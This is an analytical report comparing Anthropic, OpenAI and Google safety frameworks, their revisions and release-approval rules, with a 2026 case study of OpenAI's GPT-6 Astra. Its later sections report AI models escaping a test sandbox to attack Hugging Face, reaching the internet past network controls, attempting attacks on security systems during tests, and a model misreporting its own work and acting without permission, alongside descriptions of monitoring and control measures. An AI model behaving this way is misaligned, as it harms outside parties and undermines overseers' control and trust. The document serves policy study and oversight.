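A developer can also change the standard. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had required Anthropic to protect the model weights against most insiders, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of its policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

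The new definition of "sophisticated" included anyone who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with such access who copied the weights for money would have counted as a sophisticated insider, however simple the method. The standard still covered employees without that access, who would find it much harder to steal the weights.

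Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. The biological threat it was considering was large numbers of people using an unprotected model. A widely shared way around the filters was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. Employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. For automated AI research, the main danger was that models would sabotage the company from inside, which did not usually depend on theft.

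The argument about sabotage is fairly strong, because a model can damage the company's work without leaving the company. The argument about biological weapons is weaker, because a single thief could publish the weights and give large numbers of people an unprotected model. Google cites this possibility as a reason to protect weights, since people who obtain them may be able to remove the safeguards.

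Despite the amendment, the controls Anthropic announced with Opus 4 included some protection against insiders. Two people must authorise access to the weights, which would hinder an engineer acting alone. But if Anthropic's controls already met the old standard, it did not need to change the standard that month. If they did not, it eased the requirement just before it had to meet it. Its published reasons do not make clear which was the case.

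Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later described confusion inside the company about what ASL-3 security meant. He thought one reading was achievable but not very ambitious, while an ambitious one was not reasonably achievable. His account makes it more plausible that the company was honestly clarifying the standard, but it also means the company already knew which reading it could meet when it chose between them.

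This was the second change that spring to affect the launch. In version 2.1, from March, Anthropic had dropped its promise to define each level's evaluations in advance. It considered the promise needlessly complex because thresholds did not fall into neat levels.

### What version 3 changed

The February 2026 rewrite went much further by ending the commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not in place. GovAI traces that commitment to the first version of the policy.

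The new structure includes the industry recommendations, the Risk Reports, a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out the safety work Anthropic plans to do itself, and an appendix with the commitments that depend on competitors.

The roadmap is meant to put pressure on the company as the required safeguards used to, but missing a goal does not delay a model. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of the goals: launching several ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals are easy to mark as complete, and achieving them does not in itself put a safeguard in place.

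Version 3.1, from the same month, clarified that Anthropic could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. The company can therefore respond to missing safeguards as it would have before, and in November 2026 it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. But outsiders can no longer work out in advance when it has to stop.

### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic presented version 3.0 as a way to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent. Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, made a longer case in his own name. His argument has roughly six steps:

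1. The policies were supposed to push companies to build safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause by one company was never a central goal.
2. A public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 filters were such a target, and Anthropic would not have made them so robust without the policy.
3. The next targets were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then, except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down almost as much.
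4. A pause by Anthropic alone would probably do more harm than good. Some rivals would treat it as an opportunity, and in the current political climate the company would look alarmist.
5. An unreachable requirement distorts decisions before it applies. Staff have a reason to argue that a model is below the threshold, or that a weak version of the safeguards is enough.
6. Anthropic should therefore drop the requirement openly, report the risks as it sees them, and set itself goals that it can reach.

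The evidence for the second step is good. Filters of this kind need cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky describes how the policy gave them a common goal. He is less sure that the filters were worth all the effort. He also thinks the policy concentrated security work on a few measures, such as limits on outgoing data, when broader security might have been more useful.

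The third step is less certain than it looks, because RAND's finding that the necessary security was not yet possible applied only to its highest security level. RAND also has a lower level for defending against more routine operations by the same states. Anthropic's unpublished ASL-4 standard was to protect against theft by "state-level adversaries", though the company expected that the most dangerous research models might need something higher. Anthropic could have set ASL-4 at RAND's lower level. Meeting that level would still have been expensive, and Karnofsky may be right that two years was too short, but RAND's finding does not prove it.

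The argument about distorted decisions is persuasive, and it is consistent with how hard it is to interpret Anthropic's earlier findings that its models had not reached the higher thresholds. But it applies to any rule with serious consequences. Another remedy would have been to keep the consequence but let outsiders, rather than people with a reason to avoid it, decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky considers outside review potentially very valuable but still experimental, which is a reason to hesitate before giving reviewers the power to stop a company.

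Much then depends on whether a pause by one company would help. Karnofsky accepts that it might in some future circumstances, but he does not want to promise one because he doubts that anyone can define those circumstances in advance. His critics answer that a company that stopped and explained why could change the political climate that he treats as fixed. No leading developer has tested either prediction by halting training for a long time.

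### Is a revisable commitment a commitment?

The critics' main objection is that if Anthropic could remove the requirement to pause when it became inconvenient, a pause had always depended on whether its leaders thought it was a good idea. They say the company should therefore have presented the policy from the start as a description of its current intentions. Some report that employees had instead told them the policy was binding, comparing it to the ropes that tie a sailor to the mast, and that people had chosen jobs partly on that basis.

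Karnofsky replies that a completely new kind of policy was bound to change a lot, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what. He points out that METR's original proposal included ways out if less careful developers rushed ahead. But he wishes the first version had not given such a strong impression of a commitment to pause unilaterally.

The old text partly supports both sides. Anthropic called its policy a public commitment, and in October 2024 it described a more flexible version as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But the policy also contained the competitor clause and an amendment procedure, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose a change and the board could approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A careful reader could have known that the promise might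 change, but not that Anthropic would remove the whole requirement.

A promise that a company can revise may still influence it, if revising it is costly. Let *C* be the cost of keeping the promise and *R* the cost of changing it, including the effort, the bad publicity and the loss of staff who relied on it. If the company considers only its own costs, it keeps the promise as long as *C* is less than *R*. Suppose *R* is $200 million. If M's filters need ten more weeks and the delay costs $100 million, the company waits. If it would have to stop for two years at a cost of $10 billion, it changes the policy. (All these figures are invented.)

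This fits what happened at Anthropic. The company built the ASL-3 filters, which it could manage, and dropped the requirement that might have meant stopping for years. Karnofsky is right that a policy can be useful without being unbreakable. But the critics are right about the case that worried them most, a long pause, because that is when *C* is largest and a company is least likely to keep a promise it can revise.

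The rewrite may also have lowered *R* for the future. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and he would like future revisions to be somewhat easier. Anthropic issued version 3.4 in July 2026, the fourth update in less than five months. Several of these updates were clarifications, and version 3.2 added oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Even so, a roadmap goal will influence Anthropic less if everyone expects the company to revise it easily.

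Some critics asked why Anthropic did not keep the old policy until a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, and then use the policy's competitor clause. Using the clause would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger when people might have paid attention. Karnofsky does not think this would have been clearly wrong. He preferred to change early, partly because staff needed to know whether to work towards the old requirements or towards achievable goals. He also notes that if Anthropic proceeds with a high-risk model under version 3, it must explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. This keeps part of the old acknowledgement, but puts it in a long, regularly scheduled document.

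A notice period would make revisions harder without ruling them out. A developer could promise that changes that weaken a requirement will take effect only after six months, and never for a model already in training. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have announced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, to take effect in August, but it could not have applied the May 2025 amendment to Claude Opus 4.

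## When approval is missing, divided or overruled

Model M's release can also stall because nobody has clearly approved it, even if the evidence is complete and the filters work. What the developer may do on 10 June then depends on its decision rights, the rules on who can authorise a release and who can stop one.

### Consent, advice and reversal

A safety body can have three kinds of power over a release, and its silence has a different effect under each:

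- Consent. The developer may not release M until the body agrees. If the body is silent, M stays unreleased.
- Advice. The body gives its opinion to someone else, who decides. If the body is silent, that person may wait for it or go ahead.
- Reversal. The body can undo a decision after someone has made it. If the body is silent, the decision stands.

A body may fail to respond because it has serious doubts, a member is ill or it has a backlog. If its consent is required, any of these delays the decision. Letting the body reverse decisions instead avoids the delays, but the reversal may come too late. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recover weights it has published or instructions a user has copied. To reverse a decision, the body must also know about it, and preferably about any objections to it.

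### OpenAI's advisers and their chair

OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group in the trial framework of December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Under an appendix to the current framework, version 2, the group sends a recommendation with reasons to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, for each release that the framework covers. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to release the model.

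OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that announced the framework, lists "approving deployment" among the recommendations the group can make. According to the same passage, the group's guidance goes to the leadership for a final decision, so the group's approval is not itself consent to deploy.

If the group's members disagree, its chair decides for the group. The leadership therefore still gets an answer, but OpenAI doesn't require the chair to report the minority's objections. The chief executive might see a recommendation to release M without learning that almost half the group opposed it.

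The leadership also appoints the chair and the members. Members serve for one year, and the leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to keep experience in the group while bringing in new people. But members who want another term depend on the leadership, whose plans they may have to oppose.

OpenAI's rule on silence is unusually explicit. The leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group cannot hold up M by withholding its opinion or repeatedly asking for more studies.

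The clause also applies when the group needs more time. Staff must send the group a report on a covered model's capabilities before release, so the leadership is not allowed to keep the group uninformed, but it can decide before the group has finished reading the report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post about the company's newer safety reviews, is vaguer about the group's role, stating only that determinations "may be reviewed" with it.

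The group has more power at earlier stages. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI bases its capability thresholds on them. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, so it can require a model to go through the process even though it cannot control the outcome.

### OpenAI's board and the fast track

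The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course if necessary. This is the strongest formal check in the framework, but OpenAI does not promise to tell the committee when the leadership rejects the group's advice. The committee is given "visibility into processes", which could mean anything from a notice about every disagreement to an occasional briefing.

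OpenAI employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and they can report suspected violations. OpenAI publishes its reasons for major release decisions but does not commit to telling the public whether the group agreed with them.

The framework also has a fast track for when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because OpenAI learns something new about a model's safety. The company can then ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with the leadership on any immediate response. OpenAI sets no specific deadline for this and does not require anyone to suspend the model in the meantime.

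The fast track is for emergencies, such as discovering on 15 June that M's filters had failed. An approaching launch date is not an emergency, so the fast track would not require the group to finish an ordinary review by 10 June. The leadership does not need such a rule because it can decide without the group.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the leadership then decides as usual. The leadership could therefore reduce the group's role even if the group advised against it, unless the board stepped in. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes to the policy.

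### Anthropic's two approvers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in its methods and evidence. The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for approval. Together they decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release.

Because the policy names both people, the natural reading is that either can block approval by withholding it. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and the only deadline for their decision is the date the next Risk Report is due. It also does not state who appoints or can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the officer's refusal may last only until someone more willing to approve takes over.

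Anthropic commits to maintaining the officer's position, so leaving it vacant indefinitely would break the policy. A short vacancy is harder to judge. The officer's duties include approving "relevant" decisions about development and release, which suggests that M's release should wait for a successor. But the policy names no deputy and does not expressly forbid a release while the position is empty.

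The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the decision, the Risk Report and the internal feedback after the two executives have approved the report. The trust also gets regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, so it may learn of a problem earlier. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval of the reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days but can act before receiving their comments. It aims to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later make this compulsory.

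However, when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to existing risks, the Risk Report needs "explicit approval" from both the board and the trust, so either can block it by doing nothing. GovAI described version 3.0 as requiring these approvals when a decision was based "partly" on such an argument. Version 3.4 requires them only when the argument plays "a major role", and does not specify who judges whether it does.

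Version 3.0 also changed what the executives approve, from findings on individual models to a Risk Report on several models at once. If one of them rejected a Risk Report in August, it would therefore be unclear what should happen to a model released in July.

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, predates the trust's 2026 powers. One participant doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice, but thought the board had more power than people assumed. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may weigh the public interest against profit, the board could dismiss the chief executive even at great cost to shareholders, as long as it followed a reasonable process. The trust's new powers only partly resolve the doubt about its influence. They let it obtain better information, but they do not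 let it stop a release outside the special case about competitors' risks.

### Google's unnamed governance function

Google has the clearest consent requirement of the three companies, but it does not make clear who gives the consent. Under version 3.1 of its framework, a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level or a Tracked Capability Level (a lower threshold for significant but not severe harm) needs approval from "the appropriate governance function" before release outside the company. The governance function has to find the remaining risk acceptable, so the release must wait if it makes no finding. The same rule applies to high-risk internal uses of models that have reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment.

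Google DeepMind (2025) described a rule that a corporate governance body had to approve a safety case before a model's general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the model's severe risks are acceptably low. Version 3.1 extends this requirement to smaller external releases, although the governance function can accept the risk of giving a model to a few trusted testers without the usual capability assessment.

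In its AI responsibility update, Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Google's framework refers only to clearly defined responsibilities and escalation procedures, so it is unclear whether the forum is the framework's governance function or acts on that function's findings.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, criticises this governance section as thin because it does not say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The criticism is fair because a consent requirement protects the public better if the people who must consent are independent of those who want the launch, and outsiders cannot check that independence without knowing who must consent.

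The three companies' rules on silence compare as follows:

| Developer and decision | Who must say yes | Who can say no | Time limit | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release of a covered model | The chief executive or a designated person | The same person; the board can reverse the decision | Nothing in the text | The advisers' silence does not block release; the board's silence leaves the decision in place |
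| Anthropic, ordinary Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently either of them; nothing in the text on disagreement | A report every three to six months; nothing on the approval itself | The report lacks approval; nothing in the text stops releases meanwhile |
| Anthropic, Risk Report that relies heavily on competitors' risks | The board and the trust, as well as the two executives | Any of them, by withholding approval | Nothing in the text on the approval itself | The report lacks approval |
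| Anthropic, release between Risk Reports | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for "relevant" decisions | Apparently the same officer | Nothing in the text | Nothing in the text |
| Google, external release at or above a threshold | The "appropriate governance function" | The same body; nothing in the text on anyone else | Nothing in the text | The release waits |

### Two weeks of tests, three days to launch

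Suppose the developer has already found that M is over its biology threshold. On 7 June, three days before launch, the developer's safety reviewers ask for two more weeks to test the filters against a new attack method.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can make this request, but only as a recommendation to the chief executive. The chief executive could postpone the launch to late June, open M only to vetted users while the tests run, or launch on 10 June as planned. A launch on 10 June would still have to satisfy the rule that safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk before release. Under the framework, the group assesses whether they do, and the leadership makes the final decision. A chief executive who thinks the filters are already good enough can therefore overrule the group without openly breaking the framework.

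The board could reverse the decision if it heard about the dispute in time. If it acted on 20 June, the public would already have had M for ten days.

Anthropic's policy does not create a standing group like OpenAI's, so the request would come from the staff who assess risks or give feedback. They cannot delay M themselves, but if they persuade the Responsible Scaling Officer, the officer can refuse to approve the release. The chief executive would then have to accept the delay, change the officer's mind, or argue that the decision did not need the officer's approval. The last argument would be awkward, because the officer's duties include interpreting the policy. The trust could ask for an outside review of the Risk Report, but the reviewers' 30 days would end well after both the launch and the extra tests.

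At Google, whether M can be released on 10 June depends on the reviewers' role. If they are the governance function, they have not yet accepted the remaining risk, so M cannot be released that day. If they only advise the governance function, it can accept the risk without the tests. Two companies could therefore follow the same text and reach opposite results because of differences in internal structure that outsiders cannot see.

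Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks leave less to the approver's judgment, because Meta specifies what follows from a finding and xAI sets numerical limits for tests. Someone still has to decide whether the safeguards are finished or whether the test was sound, and the reviewers' request for two weeks would raise that question.

### Should a safety body be able to block a release?

One argument for giving the chief executive the final decision is that the board then knows whom to question when something goes wrong. A committee with a veto shares the responsibility, and executives can blame it for delays and for accidents that follow its approval.

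This argument depends on a record of who advised what. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, which helps its board, but outsiders cannot hold a chief executive responsible for overruling advice unless they learn of it. Responsibility can also stay clear when there are two approvers. Anthropic's policy identifies both people who approve a Risk Report, so each can answer for their own decision.

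Another argument against a veto is that if consent is strictly required and has no deadline, one vacancy could stop every release, including a repaired version of M that replaces one with broken filters. Cautious reviewers could also keep delaying a release, because they can always think of another test. OpenAI's clause solves this problem completely, but it also lets the leadership ignore a well-founded request as easily as one meant to stall.

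The opposing view is that approval should be harder to obtain than a halt, because a company that wrongly holds M back for two weeks can still release it afterwards, but may be unable to undo the harm from releasing it wrongly.

Requiring a second approver makes it less likely that a dangerous release is accepted, but more likely that a safe one is refused. Suppose each approver would wrongly accept a dangerous release 20% of the time and wrongly refuse a safe one 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve a release, the chance of accepting a dangerous one falls from 20% to 4% (0.2²), while the chance of refusing a safe one rises from 20% to 36% (1 − 0.8²). Both changes are 16 percentage points, so if one release in ten is dangerous, the second approver is worth having when a dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as holding back a safe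 one.

The second approver's independence matters because an approver who relies on the same summary as the chief executive, or who fears losing their job, will tend to make the same mistakes. If the two always agree, requiring a second signature does not change any decisions.

Who pays for a delay also matters. In the earlier example, M's ten-week delay cost $100 million, so a two-week delay for extra tests would cost about $20 million at the same rate. Suppose the tests have a 5% chance of revealing a serious weakness, which engineers would then repair, and a successful attack would cause $200 billion of damage. The tests are worth their cost if the weakness would have raised the chance of a successful attack by more than 1 in 500, since 5% × 1/500 × $200 billion = $20 million.

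But most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. A company that expected to bear a tenth of it would find the tests worthwhile only if the weakness raised the chance of an attack by more than one in 50. If the increase were between one in 500 and one in 50, a chief executive who considered only the company's losses would refuse tests that were worth doing for society. All these figures are invented. This is a stronger argument for a blocking power than any claim that safety staff have better judgement, because it holds even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

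The two sides are easier to reconcile if the power to block has a time limit. A safety body could be allowed to delay a release once, for up to 14 days, after which the chief executive would decide and give the board written reasons for any disagreement. The limit would prevent a filibuster while giving M's reviewers their two weeks. Withdrawing a model, restricting access or repairing its filters should need only one approval, so that one missing signature doesn't keep a dangerous version in use.

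A limited veto would achieve little if the leadership could replace anyone who used it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the whole advisory group for one-year terms, so giving the group a veto without changing how its members are appointed might mostly encourage the leadership to choose people who would not use it. If only the board could appoint and remove members, their advice would carry more weight even without a veto.

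## A full case: OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September 2026. It is the first model the company has classified as Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. In the month before the release, OpenAI had a test result it could not resolve, safeguards that were not ready, and no written standard for the level it thought Astra might have reached. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, was in force throughout. OpenAI announced most of its steps as it took them, so outsiders can compare them with the framework.

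### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing two models at the time, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Astra was not involved. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it.

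OpenAI had anticipated this kind of failure. In its framework, it explained its High threshold for cybersecurity partly by the danger that a model could get past sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. But at that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment only before large-scale internal use, and a test does not clearly count as that. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's account of 18 August, the monitoring concentrated on internal use and large training runs and did not cover every run in which a model had tools.

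After the attack, OpenAI paused all runs in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

OpenAI had also recently paused access to another model, one trained for very long tasks, after it failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI built new tests and monitoring and then restored limited access, as its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. Neither pause depended on a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

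### 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

In the first week of August, new test results and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule this out for Astra. It announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue, with the stated aim of developing the model safely. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests, and planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

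The framework has no category for a model when OpenAI cannot rule out that it has reached Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified a standard for safeguards and security. If a model is only "forecasted to reach" Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development but no halt. A company that cannot rule out Critical must at least regard it as a realistic forecast, so Astra needed the additional safeguards from 7 August, regardless of later test results. The main dispute is whether the halt rule also applied.

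### What stopped in August and what went on

On 18 August OpenAI reported, in the past tense, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. If the pause had ended by then, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face attack and covered some of Astra's training. The doubt about Critical therefore probably did not cause the pause.

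OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Before going ahead with it, the company wanted evidence from smaller runs about how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

Some Astra work also continued. OpenAI said that some training and evaluation already met the requirements, while a "significant number" of workloads did not and stayed paused. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure environments. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, described the pause more broadly, writing that Astra workloads remained paused until OpenAI had moved them.

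The new requirements included stronger isolation for code written by models and tighter limits on network access. OpenAI designed the network controls so that a breach of one workload or service would not by itself give internet access. Automated detectors now inspected a model's internal activity as it produced each piece of text, and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

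OpenAI introduced a 30-minute deadline for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot establish by then that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want a suspicious run to continue, and it sets a default for when nobody can decide. The framework does neither for the much larger decision about whether a model is Critical.

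The deadline still leaves time for harm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern, so the alert and the decision could together take an hour. In November the company introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Somebody still has to give that order, so Control Room shortens only the step after the decision.

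Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI put the amount at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, the computation used to run the models. Constantin called this a fifth of the machine, which is a little too high even for the monitored work. If 100 hours of computing need 20 more for monitoring, monitoring takes a sixth of the total. Its share of OpenAI's whole computing capacity is smaller still, because not all of the company's work needs this monitoring.

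### From the restart to the release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached Critical.

Astra had scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

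These examples do not quite match the threshold, which refers to many critical systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI may have had further evidence, or inferred that a model able to defeat these two systems could defeat many others. Either way, it chose the stricter classification while some doubt remained.

OpenAI then had to show that it could prevent people from using Astra for attacks and prevent Astra from taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. On tests designed to get past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. Refusals alone would still not stop a patient attacker. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also relied on separate filters, investigations after the fact, and stricter refusals for accounts it considered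 risky, so these figures do not measure its whole defence.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models hard tasks from the evaluation in which the Hugging Face attack had occurred, and an opportunity to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. How reassuring this result is depends partly on the number of tests. At 95% confidence, Astra's true rate of attempts could be as high as almost 6% if there were 50 tests, but only 0.6% if there were 500.

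OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that the broadly available version was coming soon but that OpenAI had declined to give a date.

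The release began two days later. OpenAI had promised to publish more detail on its tests and safeguards in the system card at launch. Outsiders therefore had little time to question the company's first Critical classification before the release, and less evidence than they would have afterward.

### Which standard did OpenAI specify?

The framework contains no standard for Critical models that, once met, would end a halt. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models and lists the security practices those models require, but it has no equivalent for Critical models.

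The closest thing to a Critical standard is the set of requirements OpenAI developed in August. On 7 August it listed the types of control it was introducing. By 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for research, and it published examples of them. It reported that the requirements were in place before the restart on 28 August. On 1 September it described the two kinds of harm that safeguards for Critical cyber capabilities must cover.

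OpenAI did not publish the complete requirements, the date it adopted them, the names of the people who approved them, or the level of protection that would count as enough. Its announcements refer to what "we" decided and do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, though the group may well have taken part.

OpenAI had not published the rewritten framework either, although it had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It had also committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so a review, which need not lead to changes, was due by April 2026, four months before Astra's results. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety announcements, still shows no new Preparedness Framework in posts from 7 October to 9 November.

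### The case that OpenAI complied

OpenAI's best defence is that it had defined stronger requirements and put them in place before the halt rule applied. The rule covers models that have reached Critical, and the company made that finding only on 1 September. On this reading, a standard already existed by then, so the rule did not require a halt.

The framework does not require OpenAI to publish a Critical standard, include it in the framework, or have anyone outside the company approve it. OpenAI could therefore meet the rule with an internal document.

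Before 1 September, OpenAI did what the framework requires for a model that it forecasts to reach Critical. It added safeguards during development and stopped the Astra work that lacked them. It also held back the largest run, which the framework did not require for a model that OpenAI had not yet classified. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework first, but it had not promised to do so.

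### The case that it did not

The framework requires sufficient safeguards during development for systems that "reach" Critical, even without a formal finding that they have. Astra may have crossed that threshold before the tests of early August, and OpenAI continued development while it was still defining what safe development would require.

OpenAI's earlier practice strengthens this objection. In February, when OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, it treated the model as High. If it had treated Astra as Critical on 7 August for the same reason, the halt rule would have applied that day. The rule would have covered the smaller training runs and all the Astra development that already met the new controls, because it stops "further development" with no exception for small or secure projects.

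A critic can also argue that OpenAI never specified a standard, since a standard should make it possible for a model to fail. OpenAI published examples of controls and the harms they should prevent, but it did not say how well the controls had to work. The company may have had precise criteria internally. If it did not, it ended the halt by deciding that its own precautions were good enough.

California's attorney general made a broader allegation in a lawsuit filed on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, CBS News reports, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer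 has identified. The allegation is unproven and mainly concerns testing before the August changes, so even if correct, it would be little evidence of whether OpenAI then followed its rules for Astra.

OpenAI has the better argument on the wording from 28 August onwards, provided that its internal requirements were as definite as it suggested. Its argument is weaker for the three weeks before that, when it was still working out what protection a Critical model needs while some of Astra's development continued. The halt rule is meant to prevent development until that is known. OpenAI's own treatment of High models suggests that an unresolved doubt should have been enough to apply the rule.

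The late framework is a clearer failure, even though it broke no firm commitment. OpenAI had expected to write the Critical standard in advance. If it had, readers could have compared its conduct with that standard, not just with OpenAI's own description of what it did.

### The pause after 20 September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

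The incident is evidence about the August requirements. OpenAI had designed its network controls so that a single breach would not give access to the internet. Either the controls did not yet fully cover this run, or they did not work as designed. Either way, the incident weakens the case for the company's earlier judgement that it was ready to resume large-scale training. Monitoring and the subsequent pause may still have kept the damage small.

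The framework did not require this pause, since it calls only for a review when safeguards seem to fail. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 had these triggers:

| Start of pause | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Attack on Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet | Until OpenAI cleared each workload |
| Probably by 4 August | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
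| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Until each workload met them |
| By 18 August | The attack and the doubt about Astra | The largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| September | Model in training reached the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |

The broadest stops followed incidents. The doubt about Critical, which the framework treats as the most serious finding, led by itself only to a selective pause. One reason may be that an incident needs less interpretation than a test score, since everyone can agree that a model reached a network it should not have. Continuing to train after an incident is also harder to explain to the public. But a developer that stops mainly after incidents loses the main advantage of capability thresholds, which can prompt it to act before anything goes wrong.

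### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of the model's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the new version had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

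OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not part of the September pause, because of its behaviour in internal tests, without waiting for an incident. This is the clearest case in 2026 of test results stopping one of the company's releases. The chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

The framework offered grounds for the same decision, although Altman did not present it that way. One way to argue that a model with dangerous cyber abilities is safe is to show that it has good values and follows instructions. The framework counts deception as evidence against such an argument. OpenAI's safety argument for GPT-6 Astra in early September relied on alignment, and the company called it its most aligned model to date. GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month later, was less aligned, so OpenAI could not simply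 have reused that argument if the new model had its predecessor's cyber abilities.

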